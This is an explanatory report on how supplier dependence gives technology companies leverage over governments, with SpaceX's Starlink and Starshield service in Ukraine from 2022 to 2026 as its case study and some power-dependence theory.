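# How AI developers and wealthy technology founders gain power over governments and infrastructure

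## What it means for a company to have power over a government

Governments rent satellite links, cloud computing and artificial intelligence from a few private companies, some of them controlled by a single founder. A state often cannot replace these services quickly, so the people who run them can sometimes influence what the state does, even in a war. Governments also have influence over these companies, because they buy from them, regulate them and can punish them.

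In October 2026, Ukrainian military drones began losing their satellite connection when they flew faster than about 160 km/h, as Marszałkowski reported in *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* (2026). The drones were using Starshield, a service for governments and militaries that the American company SpaceX runs based on Starlink, its commercial satellite internet network. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, later said the company had throttled Starlink in Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026). However, it is still disputed who ordered the limit on Starshield.

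Leverage is the ability to change what another party does because you could withhold something it needs. Dependence is how much a user would lose without a supplier, given the alternatives and the time needed to switch to them. The time matters because a replacement that arrives in two years is little use to an army fighting this month.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. Power, he argued, belongs to a relation between two parties, and each party's power comes from the other's dependence:

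- power of A over B = dependence of B on A
- power of B over A = dependence of A on B

One party depends more on another when it has more at stake in a goal that the other can help or hinder. It depends less when it can reach that goal elsewhere, taking into account how hard or expensive it would be to switch. Emerson claimed only that dependence rises and falls in these ways, and left the exact relationship to empirical work. Ukraine has a lot at stake in Starshield. Its pilots use the service to ram interceptor drones into Russia's jet-powered attack drones and to strike targets up to 125 miles from the front line (Cook, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

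Emerson equates each side's power with the other's dependence on it, and he measures which side has the advantage by the difference between the two dependences. A relation can therefore be balanced while each side has a lot of power over the other. The US government and SpaceX may have this kind of relation. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company that grew on lucrative government contracts and still has few credible competitors, so each side depends heavily on the other.

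Power in this sense is a potential, and it is hard to study because it becomes visible only when A demands something that B does not want to do. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, add that people anticipate each other's reactions. For example, an official who expects a supplier to refuse a request may never make it. Years without a dispute are therefore weak evidence that a supplier has no leverage. A government's victory in one dispute is also weak evidence if officials had already dropped the demands the supplier would have fought hardest.

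Emerson thought lopsided relations were unstable, and he described four ways to even them out. A government could come to want the service less, or it could find another source. It could also become a customer the supplier values more, or join with the supplier's other customers so that the supplier has nowhere else to sell. He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until the demand stops hurting. An army that drops long-range strikes from its plans because its supplier forbids them has reduced its costs in this sense, but it is just as exposed to the next demand.

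### When a threat is credible

Power in Emerson's sense is the most a supplier could extract, whether or not it would ever cut off supply. A threat to do so is credible only if the company would gain more from carrying it out than it would lose, including through retaliation. Hacker and Pierson similarly argue that threats to move investment away influence policy only as far as officials believe them. A firm that cannot easily move its assets has less of this influence.

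Once a government has refused a company's demand, cutting off service benefits the company only if the outage changes the government's mind or leads other customers to give in later. The exception is a company that wants to stop a particular use of its product, because the cutoff achieves that without any concession from the government.

The numbers in this example are all invented. A service is worth 100 a month more to a government than its price, and takes 18 months to replace. The supplier earns 10 a month from it. The supplier demands something that is worth 300 to it and would cost the government 500 to grant, and threatens to withdraw the service permanently. The table shows losses over the 18 months, assuming both sides know the figures.

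| Situation | Cutoff costs the government | Cutoff costs the supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other supplier | 100 × 18 = 1,800 | 10 × 18 = 180 | The government gives way |
| An equally good rival can take over in 2 months | 100 × 2 = 200 | 180 | The government refuses |
| A rival worth 70 a month can take over in 2 months | 100 × 2 + 30 × 16 = 680 | 180 | The government gives way |
| No rival, but the government can cancel other business that earns the supplier 40 a month | 1,800 | 180 + 40 × 18 = 900 | The supplier backs down |

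A good second supplier reduces what the government would lose. The weaker rival in the third row is ready just as soon, but the government would still rather pay 500 than lose 680. The government's power to punish the supplier instead raises the supplier's costs. In the last row, the government is as dependent as in the first, but the supplier would have to spend 900 to win 300.

That last row also assumes that the government can do without the other business it cancels. If the same company launches the government's satellites, cancelling hurts the government as well, and its threat to retaliate has to pass the same test as the supplier's threat. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists other ways a state can weaken an AI company, including antitrust cases, fines, export controls and limits on access to chips, electricity and public computing. Most of these are far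 more useful to the government of the country where the company has its staff and assets than to a foreign government that buys from it.

A supplier can also threaten to suspend service temporarily. Each month of suspension costs the government 100 and the supplier 10. A demand worth only 50 to the supplier would not justify a permanent cutoff, which would cost the supplier 180, but it would justify a suspension of up to five months, which would cost the government 500. The supplier's risk is that the government starts looking for a replacement in the first week.

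### Other kinds of influence

Companies influence governments in several ways at once, and it is easy to put everything down to leverage. A question for each helps to tell them apart:

- *Leverage*: would the government act differently because it fears losing the service?
- *Market power*: could the company raise its price well above cost and keep most of its customers?
- *Lobbying*: is the company trying to persuade officials who could turn it down and lose nothing they need?
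- *Regulatory capture*: does a regulator habitually favour the industry it oversees over the public?
- *Corruption*: does an official get a private benefit in exchange for a decision?

Market power is different from leverage, though the two are especially easy to confuse because a lack of rivals increases both. A monopolist has almost no leverage over a ministry that could do without its product for a year. But if a ministry has built its systems around one firm's software, that firm can have a lot of leverage over it even with a small share of the market.

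Political scientists usually distinguish between instrumental and structural power. Instrumental power is influence a business gains through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations or holding office. Structural power is influence a business has because officials fear that the economy will suffer if it invests less, whether or not it asks for anything. Woll (2016), following the political scientist Tasha Fairfield, separates the two by their means. Instrumental power works through political channels and resources, while structural power works through market decisions, including ones that firms have yet to make.

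Charles Lindblom made the best-known version of the structural argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In Hacker and Pierson's summary, private firms decide where and how much to invest, those decisions determine jobs and wages, and voters turn on politicians when the economy declines. Officials therefore protect profits even when no company asks them to. The pressure arises "automatically and apolitically" from separate decisions in thousands of enterprises.

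Critics answered that market economies tax and regulate in very different ways, which is hard to explain if every government faces the same pressure. Hacker and Pierson accept this and conclude that structural power varies with circumstances. It is strongest where capital can leave easily. It can keep a proposal off the agenda, but the details of a law depend more on lobbying. Policies that do not affect profits do not trigger it. In their case study of the American welfare state, individual states held back from social programmes for fear of losing firms to their neighbours, and employers lost much of that protection when the Great Depression moved social policy to the federal government.

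Lindblom was mostly describing business as a whole. Whether one firm can have structural power by itself depends on its share of the economy's investment. *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016), a post by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on the blog Duck of Minerva, says that businesses shape the political agenda "collectively and sometimes individually".

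A supplier's leverage over a government customer is more specific than the structural power Lindblom describes. The government could lose a particular service, perhaps tomorrow, while Lindblom's politicians could lose jobs and growth over some years. Structural power becomes a deliberate threat when a company makes its investment conditional on a policy. Officials then have reason to ask, as they would with a supplier's threat, whether the company would carry it out. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, by Young, Banerjee and Schwartz, describes businesses in the Obama years that combined disinvestment with demands for policy changes.

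### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a point in a system that many users must pass through and that one party can close or narrow. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the main theory of how chokepoints confer power. Farrell and Newman observe that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more links than anything else. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what flows through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

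A state needs domestic institutions that let it give the order, as well as the authority to do so. In the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both obtain information and exclude other countries, as long as they agreed. In internet communications, the United States could require companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that they exclude other countries.

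Farrell and Newman argued against a more optimistic school, which includes Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. That school holds that networks have several hubs, dependence is usually mutual, and lopsided relations even out as newcomers fill the gaps. The same disagreement applies to satellites and AI. If Keohane and Nye are right, a government that depends on one supplier today can expect more choice later. Farrell and Newman's view implies that it cannot expect more choice by waiting, because such networks tend to become concentrated.

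Their theory is about states, however, and the companies that run the hubs appear in it mainly as things a government controls. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition more broadly, so that any "actor" able to exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage can hold this power, including a company. The mechanism is then different, because a state needs laws to make the hub act, whereas a company that owns the hub needs only a decision by whoever runs it. The company is still in some country's jurisdiction, and that country's government may be able to overrule it.

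### The companies and people involved

SpaceX launches rockets and runs Starlink and Starshield. Musk founded it and is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Since February 2026 it has owned xAI, the AI developer behind the chatbot Grok. (In this report, an AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models.) xAI had bought the owner of the social network X in March 2025, so SpaceX acquired X as well. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, accounts for both purchases as deals between entities under common control, meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the company being bought.

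*Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) reported the merger as a step ahead of that sale. xAI needed the help. Bloomberg Government described it as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies. *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (Axios, 2026) cited an analyst at the data firm PitchBook who saw the merger as strategic and expected launch, broadband, defence work and AI to reinforce one another inside one company. A government that buys more than one of these will find it harder to punish SpaceX in one market without worrying about another.

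SpaceX has since gone public, and Musk has kept control. An August 2026 filing put his stake at 48.4%, but he has held more than 82% of the votes since the listing, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*. His share of the votes is larger than his stake mostly because one class of shares carries ten votes each.

Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, develops the Claude models. Its filing for a stock-market listing creates five classes of common stock but offers only one for sale, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. Google, which Alphabet owns, develops the Gemini models and also rents out cloud computing. Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook and trains its own AI models. Amazon, which Jeff Bezos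 founded, and Microsoft are the other large American sellers of cloud computing. These companies argue with the US defence department, usually called the Pentagon after its headquarters, more often than with any other customer.

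## The power to switch off a service: Starlink in Ukraine from 2022

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that works only with the satellites SpaceX operates. A tank's manufacturer can withhold spare parts after delivery, but the tank keeps driving in the meantime. SpaceX can cut off a terminal's service at any moment by changing settings on its own network. It doesn't need to send anyone to the front or get the user's cooperation, and it can restore service just as easily.

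SpaceX can limit service by area (geofencing), by terminal or by speed. Starlink's coverage map is made up of hexagonal cells, and SpaceX decides where service is available. Ordinary customers face such limits too. Starlink prohibits use in motion on land in Japan, Spain and several other countries, and some of its travel plans work only within 12 nautical miles of shore. SpaceX does not officially operate in Russia, so Ukrainian drones lose their connection when they cross the border, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026).

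Each terminal also has its own identification number, so SpaceX can accept some terminals and block others in the same area. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence tells owners that a blocked terminal will work again once it is on the approved list.

Starlink's speed limits began as a commercial matter. The aviation outlet AIN (2025) reported that SpaceX had told customers on its mobile plans it would lower their maximum travel speed from 550 to 450 mph, starting in November 2025, to improve network performance. In March 2026 SpaceX cut the maximum to 100 mph and directed customers who travel faster to its aviation plans, according to iPad Pilot News' *Starlink Update* (2026). Ukraine's military drones ran into the same 100 mph limit that October, two Ukrainian officials said in NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026).

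All of these methods can block the wrong users. A geofence cuts off both armies in the area, and a speed limit stops Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones. Blocking individual terminals is more selective, but only if SpaceX knows who is using each one.

### The emergency supply of 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals, and Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. SpaceX could respond quickly partly because it had already been discussing service in Ukraine with the US government, according to documents that Reuters (2025) reviewed. Ukraine urgently needed a replacement for another satellite operator's service, which Western officials have said a Russian cyberattack disrupted early in the war.

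Front-line units used Starlink to talk to their commanders, stream video from drones and aim artillery. The government used it to reach state data it had moved to the cloud. "The whole state was preserved," Vadym Prystaiko, then Ukraine's ambassador to Britain, told Reuters. By the autumn Ukraine had about 20,000 terminals.

SpaceX decided where Starlink terminals worked in Ukraine. This was residual control, the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open, which usually stays with whoever owns and operates the asset. In the first year, little in writing limited that power. Donors and the Ukrainian government had paid for many of the terminals, but owning a terminal gave them no control over the satellites.

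### Crimea: a request that Musk refused

In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones loaded with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. The drones depended on Starlink and lost their connection on the way. A year later Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had secretly told his engineers that night to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast.

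Musk immediately objected, saying that SpaceX had never activated coverage there and that he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to extend it to Sevastopol. Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk’s biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one controversial detail*, reports that Isaacson then corrected himself twice. He first wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage as far as Crimea, and that Musk had declined to enable it. A day later he added that he had mistakenly thought Musk set the policy on the night of the attack, whereas Musk "now says" it was already in place and the Ukrainians did not know.

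Nobody disputes the core of the corrected story, that Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage and he refused. The date of the policy is less certain, because Isaacson got it from Musk. The wording also varies. The Washington Post's correction, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, says that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack, while Musk says it was never on. Some later accounts still repeat Isaacson's original version, including Meduza's and The Insider's *No connection*, an otherwise careful report from early 2026.

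Musk gave two reasons for refusing. He first said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". A few days later he said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from switching on service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president, but none came. Snopes (2023) asked the US Treasury whether the sanctions forbade this and had received no reply when it published. The two reasons are compatible, but the first would make the refusal Musk's own choice, based on a fear of escalation, while the second would mean he was complying with a choice the US government had already made.

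Several US senators thought the decision was Musk's, and objected. Jack Reed said that no private citizen could "have the last word when it comes to U.S. national security" (Fortune, 2023). In *Who Holds the Switch?*, Lunić (2026) uses the episode to define "switch power". A provider has it when its infrastructure is central to an operation, no comparable substitute exists, none could arrive in time, and the provider has real discretion over access. The first three conditions amount to dependence in Emerson's sense. The sanctions matter to the fourth, because a company that only carries out a government's rules has no switch power of its own.

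### Kherson: an order to cut coverage

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had gone further around the same time. Three people familiar with the order said he told Michael Nicolls, a senior Starlink engineer, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region north of the Black Sea that Ukraine was trying to retake. One of the three said Nicolls told colleagues, "We have to do this." Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the areas they served went dark on an internal map. The order also affected other areas Russia had seized, including part of Donetsk province.

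Ukrainian troops lost communications in the middle of an offensive. They lost contact with drones watching Russian forces, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the outage was why troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine still took Beryslav and the city of Kherson later.

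The three people believed Musk feared nuclear escalation. On 21 September Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if Russia's territorial integrity were at risk, and some senior US officials took the threat seriously. Musk spent weeks in private talks with members of the Biden administration. A former White House staffer said Musk asked them whether they knew where and how Ukraine was using Starlink on the battlefield.

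A SpaceX spokesperson called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. Musk and Nicolls did not respond to Reuters. Musk had written in March 2025 that, however much he disagreed with Ukraine policy, Starlink "will never turn off its terminals" (quoted in Zadorozhnyy, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*).

The outage itself is well established. Taras Tymochko, a military signals specialist, told Reuters it lasted several hours, and Maryna Tsirkun, a drone expert, said the one she experienced lasted several days. CNN also reported on it within weeks, in Marquardt's article *Musk’s SpaceX says it can no longer pay for critical satellite services*. His sources said service had failed without warning along the entire front line as it stood on 30 September. Musk did not dispute the outage at the time, and said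 that what was happening on the battlefield was classified.

The account of Musk's order and his reasons for it comes from the three unnamed people. One dated the shutdown to 30 September, and the others said only that it happened around then. Reuters could not establish exactly how long it lasted, how far it extended, or whether US officials spoke to Musk about it afterwards. The claim about Beryslav comes from two other unnamed people, and it also depends on a judgement about cause, which is hard to make for any single failure in a battle.

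Reuters' version is probably right in outline, but it depends on people's memories of an order given almost three years earlier. There may be a more innocent explanation, that the troops advanced past the edge of an existing geofence, as the sea drones did off Crimea. Tsirkun's description would fit this: "When we started to proceed there was not a connection." But Reuters' three sources said that coverage had previously reached Ukraine's pre-war border with Russia. A sudden failure along the whole front on one day also looks more like SpaceX drawing a new boundary than like many units reaching an old one.

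### The funding dispute and the 2023 contract

On 8 September 2022, SpaceX wrote to the Pentagon that it could not go on funding Starlink in Ukraine as it had, and asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Ukraine's government and military use. In July, Ukraine's top general had asked Musk for 6,200 more terminals, plus 500 a month to replace the ones the army was losing in combat. SpaceX wanted the Pentagon to pay for those as well, and put the total at $124 million for the rest of the year.

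The documents that Marquardt obtained indicate that SpaceX donated only part of the Starlink service in Ukraine. By SpaceX's own figures, governments and other donors had paid some or all of the cost of about 85% of the terminals, and about 30% of the cost of the connections. SpaceX valued its best service at $4,500 a month per terminal and said it had offered this level to every terminal in Ukraine, although most users had signed up for a $500 plan. Ordinary customers in Ukraine paid $60 a month. One senior defence official complained that SpaceX had "the gall to look like heroes".

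In mid-October 2022, Musk publicly demanded help with funding Starlink in Ukraine, then dropped the demand a day later. *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine* (Barton, 2022) reports that before he dropped it, the Pentagon had said it was looking at other options as well as talking to SpaceX. The talks continued afterward. "Everyone in our building knows we're going to pay them," a senior Pentagon official told CNN (Marquardt and Lyngaas, *Ukraine suffered a comms outage when 1,300 SpaceX satellite units went offline*).

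That outage began on 24 October. Ukraine had bought the 1,300 terminals from a British company in March and used them in combat. SpaceX charged $2,500 a month for each, and the bill had reached almost $20 million by September, when Ukraine could no longer pay. Ukraine asked Britain to take over the $3.25 million monthly cost, but the two countries' ministries agreed that other military needs came first, and the terminals went offline.

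In June 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to provide service in Ukraine but did not disclose the contract's price or length (Defense News, 2023). The research firm Quilty Space later put the agreement at $537 million. A further contract increased the number of terminals in Ukraine with Starshield access from 500 to 3,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024).

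Not every request for payment is coercion. SpaceX had given away a lot of service, and the Pentagon was already paying for much of Ukraine's defence, so it might have paid for Starlink without pressure. But the official's remark suggests that "other options" was a weak reply. The Pentagon needed the service to continue and knew it would end up paying, even after Musk had publicly withdrawn the demand.

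The contract settled who would pay for the service, but it is much less clear that it settled what Ukraine could do with it. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps, which she did not describe, to prevent such use, including for drone attacks. Ukrainian drone specialists have since told Reuters that some attack drones carry Starlink antennas, so those steps were either narrow or temporary.

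### Cutting off Russian users in 2026

Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals since 2023. SpaceX and Ukraine did not disable most of them, probably because Ukrainian units had even more unregistered terminals. Fedorov said in February 2024 that cutting off service near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drones.

In late 2025 Russia began fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones. Satellite control made the drones resistant to jamming and let pilots chase moving targets far behind the front. On 27 January 2026 a drone that Russia reportedly steered through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defence minister, asked SpaceX for help.

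SpaceX first imposed a speed limit. By 31 January, any terminal in Ukraine that stayed above 90 km/h for two minutes would restart, which made it useless on a fast drone. Two days later, Fedorov announced a whitelist of approved terminals, and SpaceX would block the rest. Soldiers submitted their terminal numbers through the army's battlefield software. Civilians with several terminals had to bring them to a government office, so that collaborators could not register them remotely for Russia. Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access* describes an early version of the whitelist that officials updated only once a day.

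Russian military bloggers reported losing service on 4 February. Ukraine said the next day that SpaceX had deactivated the terminals Russia was using, but Reuters could not immediately determine how many (*Starlink used by Russian forces deactivated on battlefield, Ukraine says*, 2026). Russian units went back to radios, field telephones and fibre-optic cable. Rubicon, the Russian drone centre behind many of the long-range strikes, had still not posted any new videos of those strikes when The Insider published its report.

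The cutoff's effect on the wider fighting is harder to judge. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any of the next seven days, but January and February averaged about 180 a day, so 1 February was probably just an unusually violent day. Ukrainian forces retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week by one calculation, or 49 by a more cautious estimate that counted only part of the front. NATO officials credited the cutoff for the gains, but The Insider points out that Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area.

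The whitelist also caused problems for Ukrainian soldiers. Some, who had bought their own terminals or received them from volunteers, feared that registration would lead to confiscation, and others had trouble reconnecting. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Countering russian drones* that the speed limit would also apply to approved terminals, which would work only when stationary or moving slowly. Russia tried to get around the whitelist by paying Ukrainians to register terminals on its behalf and pressuring the families of prisoners of war to do the same. In a separate scheme, two agents used forged passports to activate 76 terminals for Russia before the SSU, Ukraine's security service, caught them.

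In this case, SpaceX used its control at the request of the government it was serving. Ukraine decided which terminals belonged on the list, but it could not have enforced the list without the company. For years, Russian forces had used the same network on Ukrainian territory, and Ukraine had no way to disconnect them.

### Refusing, withdrawing and degrading

A supplier can refuse to extend a service, withdraw it while someone is using it, or leave it on in a weaker or narrower form. SpaceX has done all three in Ukraine, if Reuters' report about Kherson is correct.

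| Case | What SpaceX did | Type | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, September 2022 | Declined to switch on coverage | Refusal | Nothing |
| Kherson, September 2022 | Cut active coverage, according to Reuters' sources | Withdrawal | No known demand |
| 1,300 terminals, October 2022 | Disconnected them over unpaid bills | Withdrawal | Payment |
| Ukrainian users, early 2026 | Limited their speed | Degradation | Nothing; Ukraine was seeking its help |
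| Russian users, February 2026 | Blocked their terminals | Withdrawal | Nothing |

SpaceX had leverage over Ukraine only in the case of the unpaid bills, when Ukraine could get its service back by meeting a demand. Off Crimea, SpaceX made the attack impossible with the Starlink service Ukraine had. That was power over an outcome rather than bargaining power, and such power can matter more.

A supplier, such as an arms company, can normally decline an order without leaving the customer worse off than before. Refusal becomes leverage when the customer needs the extra service and cannot get it elsewhere, and the supplier attaches a condition. A refusal can also affect the customer much as a shutdown would, as it did with the sea drones, whose crews believed they had coverage and did not know about the boundary. After the Kherson outage, SpaceX also seems to have gained a regular opportunity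 to refuse. One of Marquardt's sources said that Ukraine then had to ask for service in each area it liberated, which gave the company a say in every advance.

Withdrawing service gives a supplier the most leverage because users have organized their work around it. By Ukrainian estimates, the Russian army would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command after losing service in February 2026, and Ukraine relies on Starlink far more heavily than Russia did. But a withdrawal also drives customers to look for alternatives, as Ukraine and several European governments have done.

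If a supplier degrades a service instead of cutting it off, the customer keeps paying and remains dependent, so it still has something to lose in a later dispute. Deliberate degradation can also be hard to recognise. Soldiers at Kherson could not tell whether they were facing a technical fault, sabotage or something else. Accidental failures also happen, as in July 2025, when a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for several hours, including along the Ukrainian front. This ambiguity helps a company that wants to stop a particular use without an argument. It is much less useful for extracting a concession, because a customer that does not know its service is being deliberately limited has no reason to offer anything.

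SpaceX's ability to cut off service can influence governments even if the company threatens no one. Ukraine was worried about a cutoff, so it rotated its 1,300 terminals out before they lost service. The Pentagon wanted SpaceX's commitments in writing "because we worry he'll change his mind", an official told CNN, referring to Musk. After the Kherson outage, Ukraine's government tried to win Musk over, and within weeks Fedorov publicly said he trusted the service. In Italy, a person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views told Reuters that the country needed "assurances that we can't be shut down" before relying on Starlink for secure communications.

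Musk's statements probably add to the caution. In the same month that he promised never to turn off Ukraine's terminals, he wrote that the army's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". Military planners who believe the promise still have to consider what would happen if he broke it, and they may have dropped some operations as a result.

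## Who decides when the government is the customer: the Starshield limits of late 2026

Few written terms limited what Musk could do with Starlink in Ukraine in 2022. Starshield, by contrast, operates under a contract, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer. A congressional aide said in the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) that worries in Congress about Musk's control of Starlink were part of the reason for creating Starshield. The limits of October and November 2026 are therefore a test of whether a government gains control of a service by paying for it.

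### Paying, owning and operating

No contract can cover everything that might happen. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on this fact in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). A contract gives each party specific rights, such as a certain number of connections at a certain price. Listing every other possible use of an asset would cost too much, so somebody ends up with the right to decide the uses the contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart called this right residual control and defined the owner of an asset as whoever has it.

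Their theory also predicts that people will hesitate to build around an asset they do not control, because the owner can demand more once it is too late to switch. Ukraine still built interceptors, strike drones and tactics around a satellite link it did not control, probably because it had no comparable alternative.

Grossman and Hart were writing about the right to decide, but in a war the ability to decide matters just as much. If SpaceX slows a service in breach of its contract, the government can sue or withhold payment, but the drones still lose their connection that night. The network's operator can therefore decide questions the contract leaves open and, until someone enforces the contract, some that it settles.

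In Ukraine, the Pentagon pays for the Starshield service and SpaceX operates the network. Ukrainian troops hold the terminals, some of which Poland and other NATO governments helped pay for, according to YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026). The contract is between SpaceX and the US government, so Ukraine probably has no right of its own to enforce it.

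The name Starshield adds to the confusion because it covers both a service that runs on Starlink's commercial satellites and a set of satellites that the Pentagon has bought outright, including a spy constellation for the National Reconnaissance Office. Musk said on 15 October that the US government owns and controls Starshield systems. That may be true of the satellites the government bought, but Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, pointed out in a letter to Musk that Ukraine's service uses the commercial ones.

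### The limits in October and November

Accounts of when the October limits began differ by a day or two. Nine senators wrote that they began between 12 and 14 October, in a letter published with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026). According to Ukrainian reports, they began the night before 14 October. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said the armed forces had received no warning and the limits had disrupted several missions, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

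The limit may have been tighter at first. Drones near Huliaipole, in the south-east, lost their connection for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h, according to h.ua's *SpaceX обмежила швидкість Starlink для ЗСУ* (2026). Ukrainian military tests on 14 October found restrictions above roughly 100 km/h. That evening, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said the terminals now worked at up to 160 km/h, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*.

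The senators wrote that Ukraine's service had no speed limit before October. The new limit matched the 100 mph cap that SpaceX had put on its ordinary mobile plans in March. Someone may have removed Starshield's exemption from that commercial cap, which would have been quick to do and to reverse. The removal could have resulted from a deliberate order or a careless mistake.

Trump said on 23 October that Musk had lifted the limits. The US military and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said they were still in force, according to h.ua's *Пентагон відмовився розслідувати збої Starlink і Starshield в Україні* (2026). Zelensky announced the next day that both services were back to their earlier speeds.

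Ukrainian units recorded the cap again on 9 November, and Zelensky made it public on the 12th, nearly three weeks after the service had recovered, as Zoria reported in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026). Sources in Ukraine's defence ministry said that this time it applied over the front line and Russian-occupied land, but not over land that Ukraine held.

The limits were still in force in late November. *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (New Voice of Ukraine) reports that Zelensky complained about them to Bloomberg. *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC* (Goncharova, 2026) reports that he then complained to the BBC. YAC News described the cap as still in place on 29 November.

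### Why 160 km/h is too slow

The operator of an interceptor drone steers it into its target, so the drone is of little use once the connection drops. Ground radio often cannot reach drones near the front or beyond it, so operators rely on satellites. The cap forces operators to fly their drones slowly or lose control of them. Cook reported that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their previous speed, which implies that they had been reaching about 320 km/h.

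*100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Russia's Geran-5 jet drone can fly at up to 600 km/h. Suppose one flies straight at that speed and an interceptor is waiting 5 km to the side of its path. At 160 km/h, the interceptor needs almost two minutes to reach the path, and the Geran covers 19 km in that time. At 320 km/h, it needs less than a minute, and the Geran covers about 9 km. The cap therefore doubles the distance at which the crew has to spot the target and predict its course.

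The difference is even greater against a jet drone flying at 300 km/h. An interceptor that can reach 320 km/h can chase it from behind and has time to try again after a miss, while one that can reach only 160 km/h has to be in front of it.

The second round of limits came as Russia was using many more of these drones. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 in November, 12 times as many as in August. Zelensky said drones were hitting electrical substations because interceptors could no longer reach the drones near the front. Cook reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, expected the limits to put more strain on fighter jets and portable missiles.

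It is unclear how much damage the limits caused. One Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new cap, but slower flights should still have been possible, so he may have been counting only the fast ones. Zelensky told the BBC that Ukraine was intercepting about 70 per cent of Russia's fastest drones, which suggests that Ukraine's air defences were still working. Ukrainian officials have not published an estimate of the deaths or damage caused by the limits, and any estimate would have to separate the effect of the limits from that of Russia's much larger attacks.

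The limits also hampered Ukraine's medium-range strike drones. But Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the October changes had affected military operations only briefly and had harmed civilians more.

### The competing accounts

Musk said on 15 October that the US military or the president decides any limit on Starshield. The same day, Reuters cited two US officials and a Western official in reporting that an order to limit the service for Ukraine had come from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). The officials said Defense Department leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but did not say who had made the decision. A senior US official denied that the president had ever asked for this, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether anyone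 else there had.

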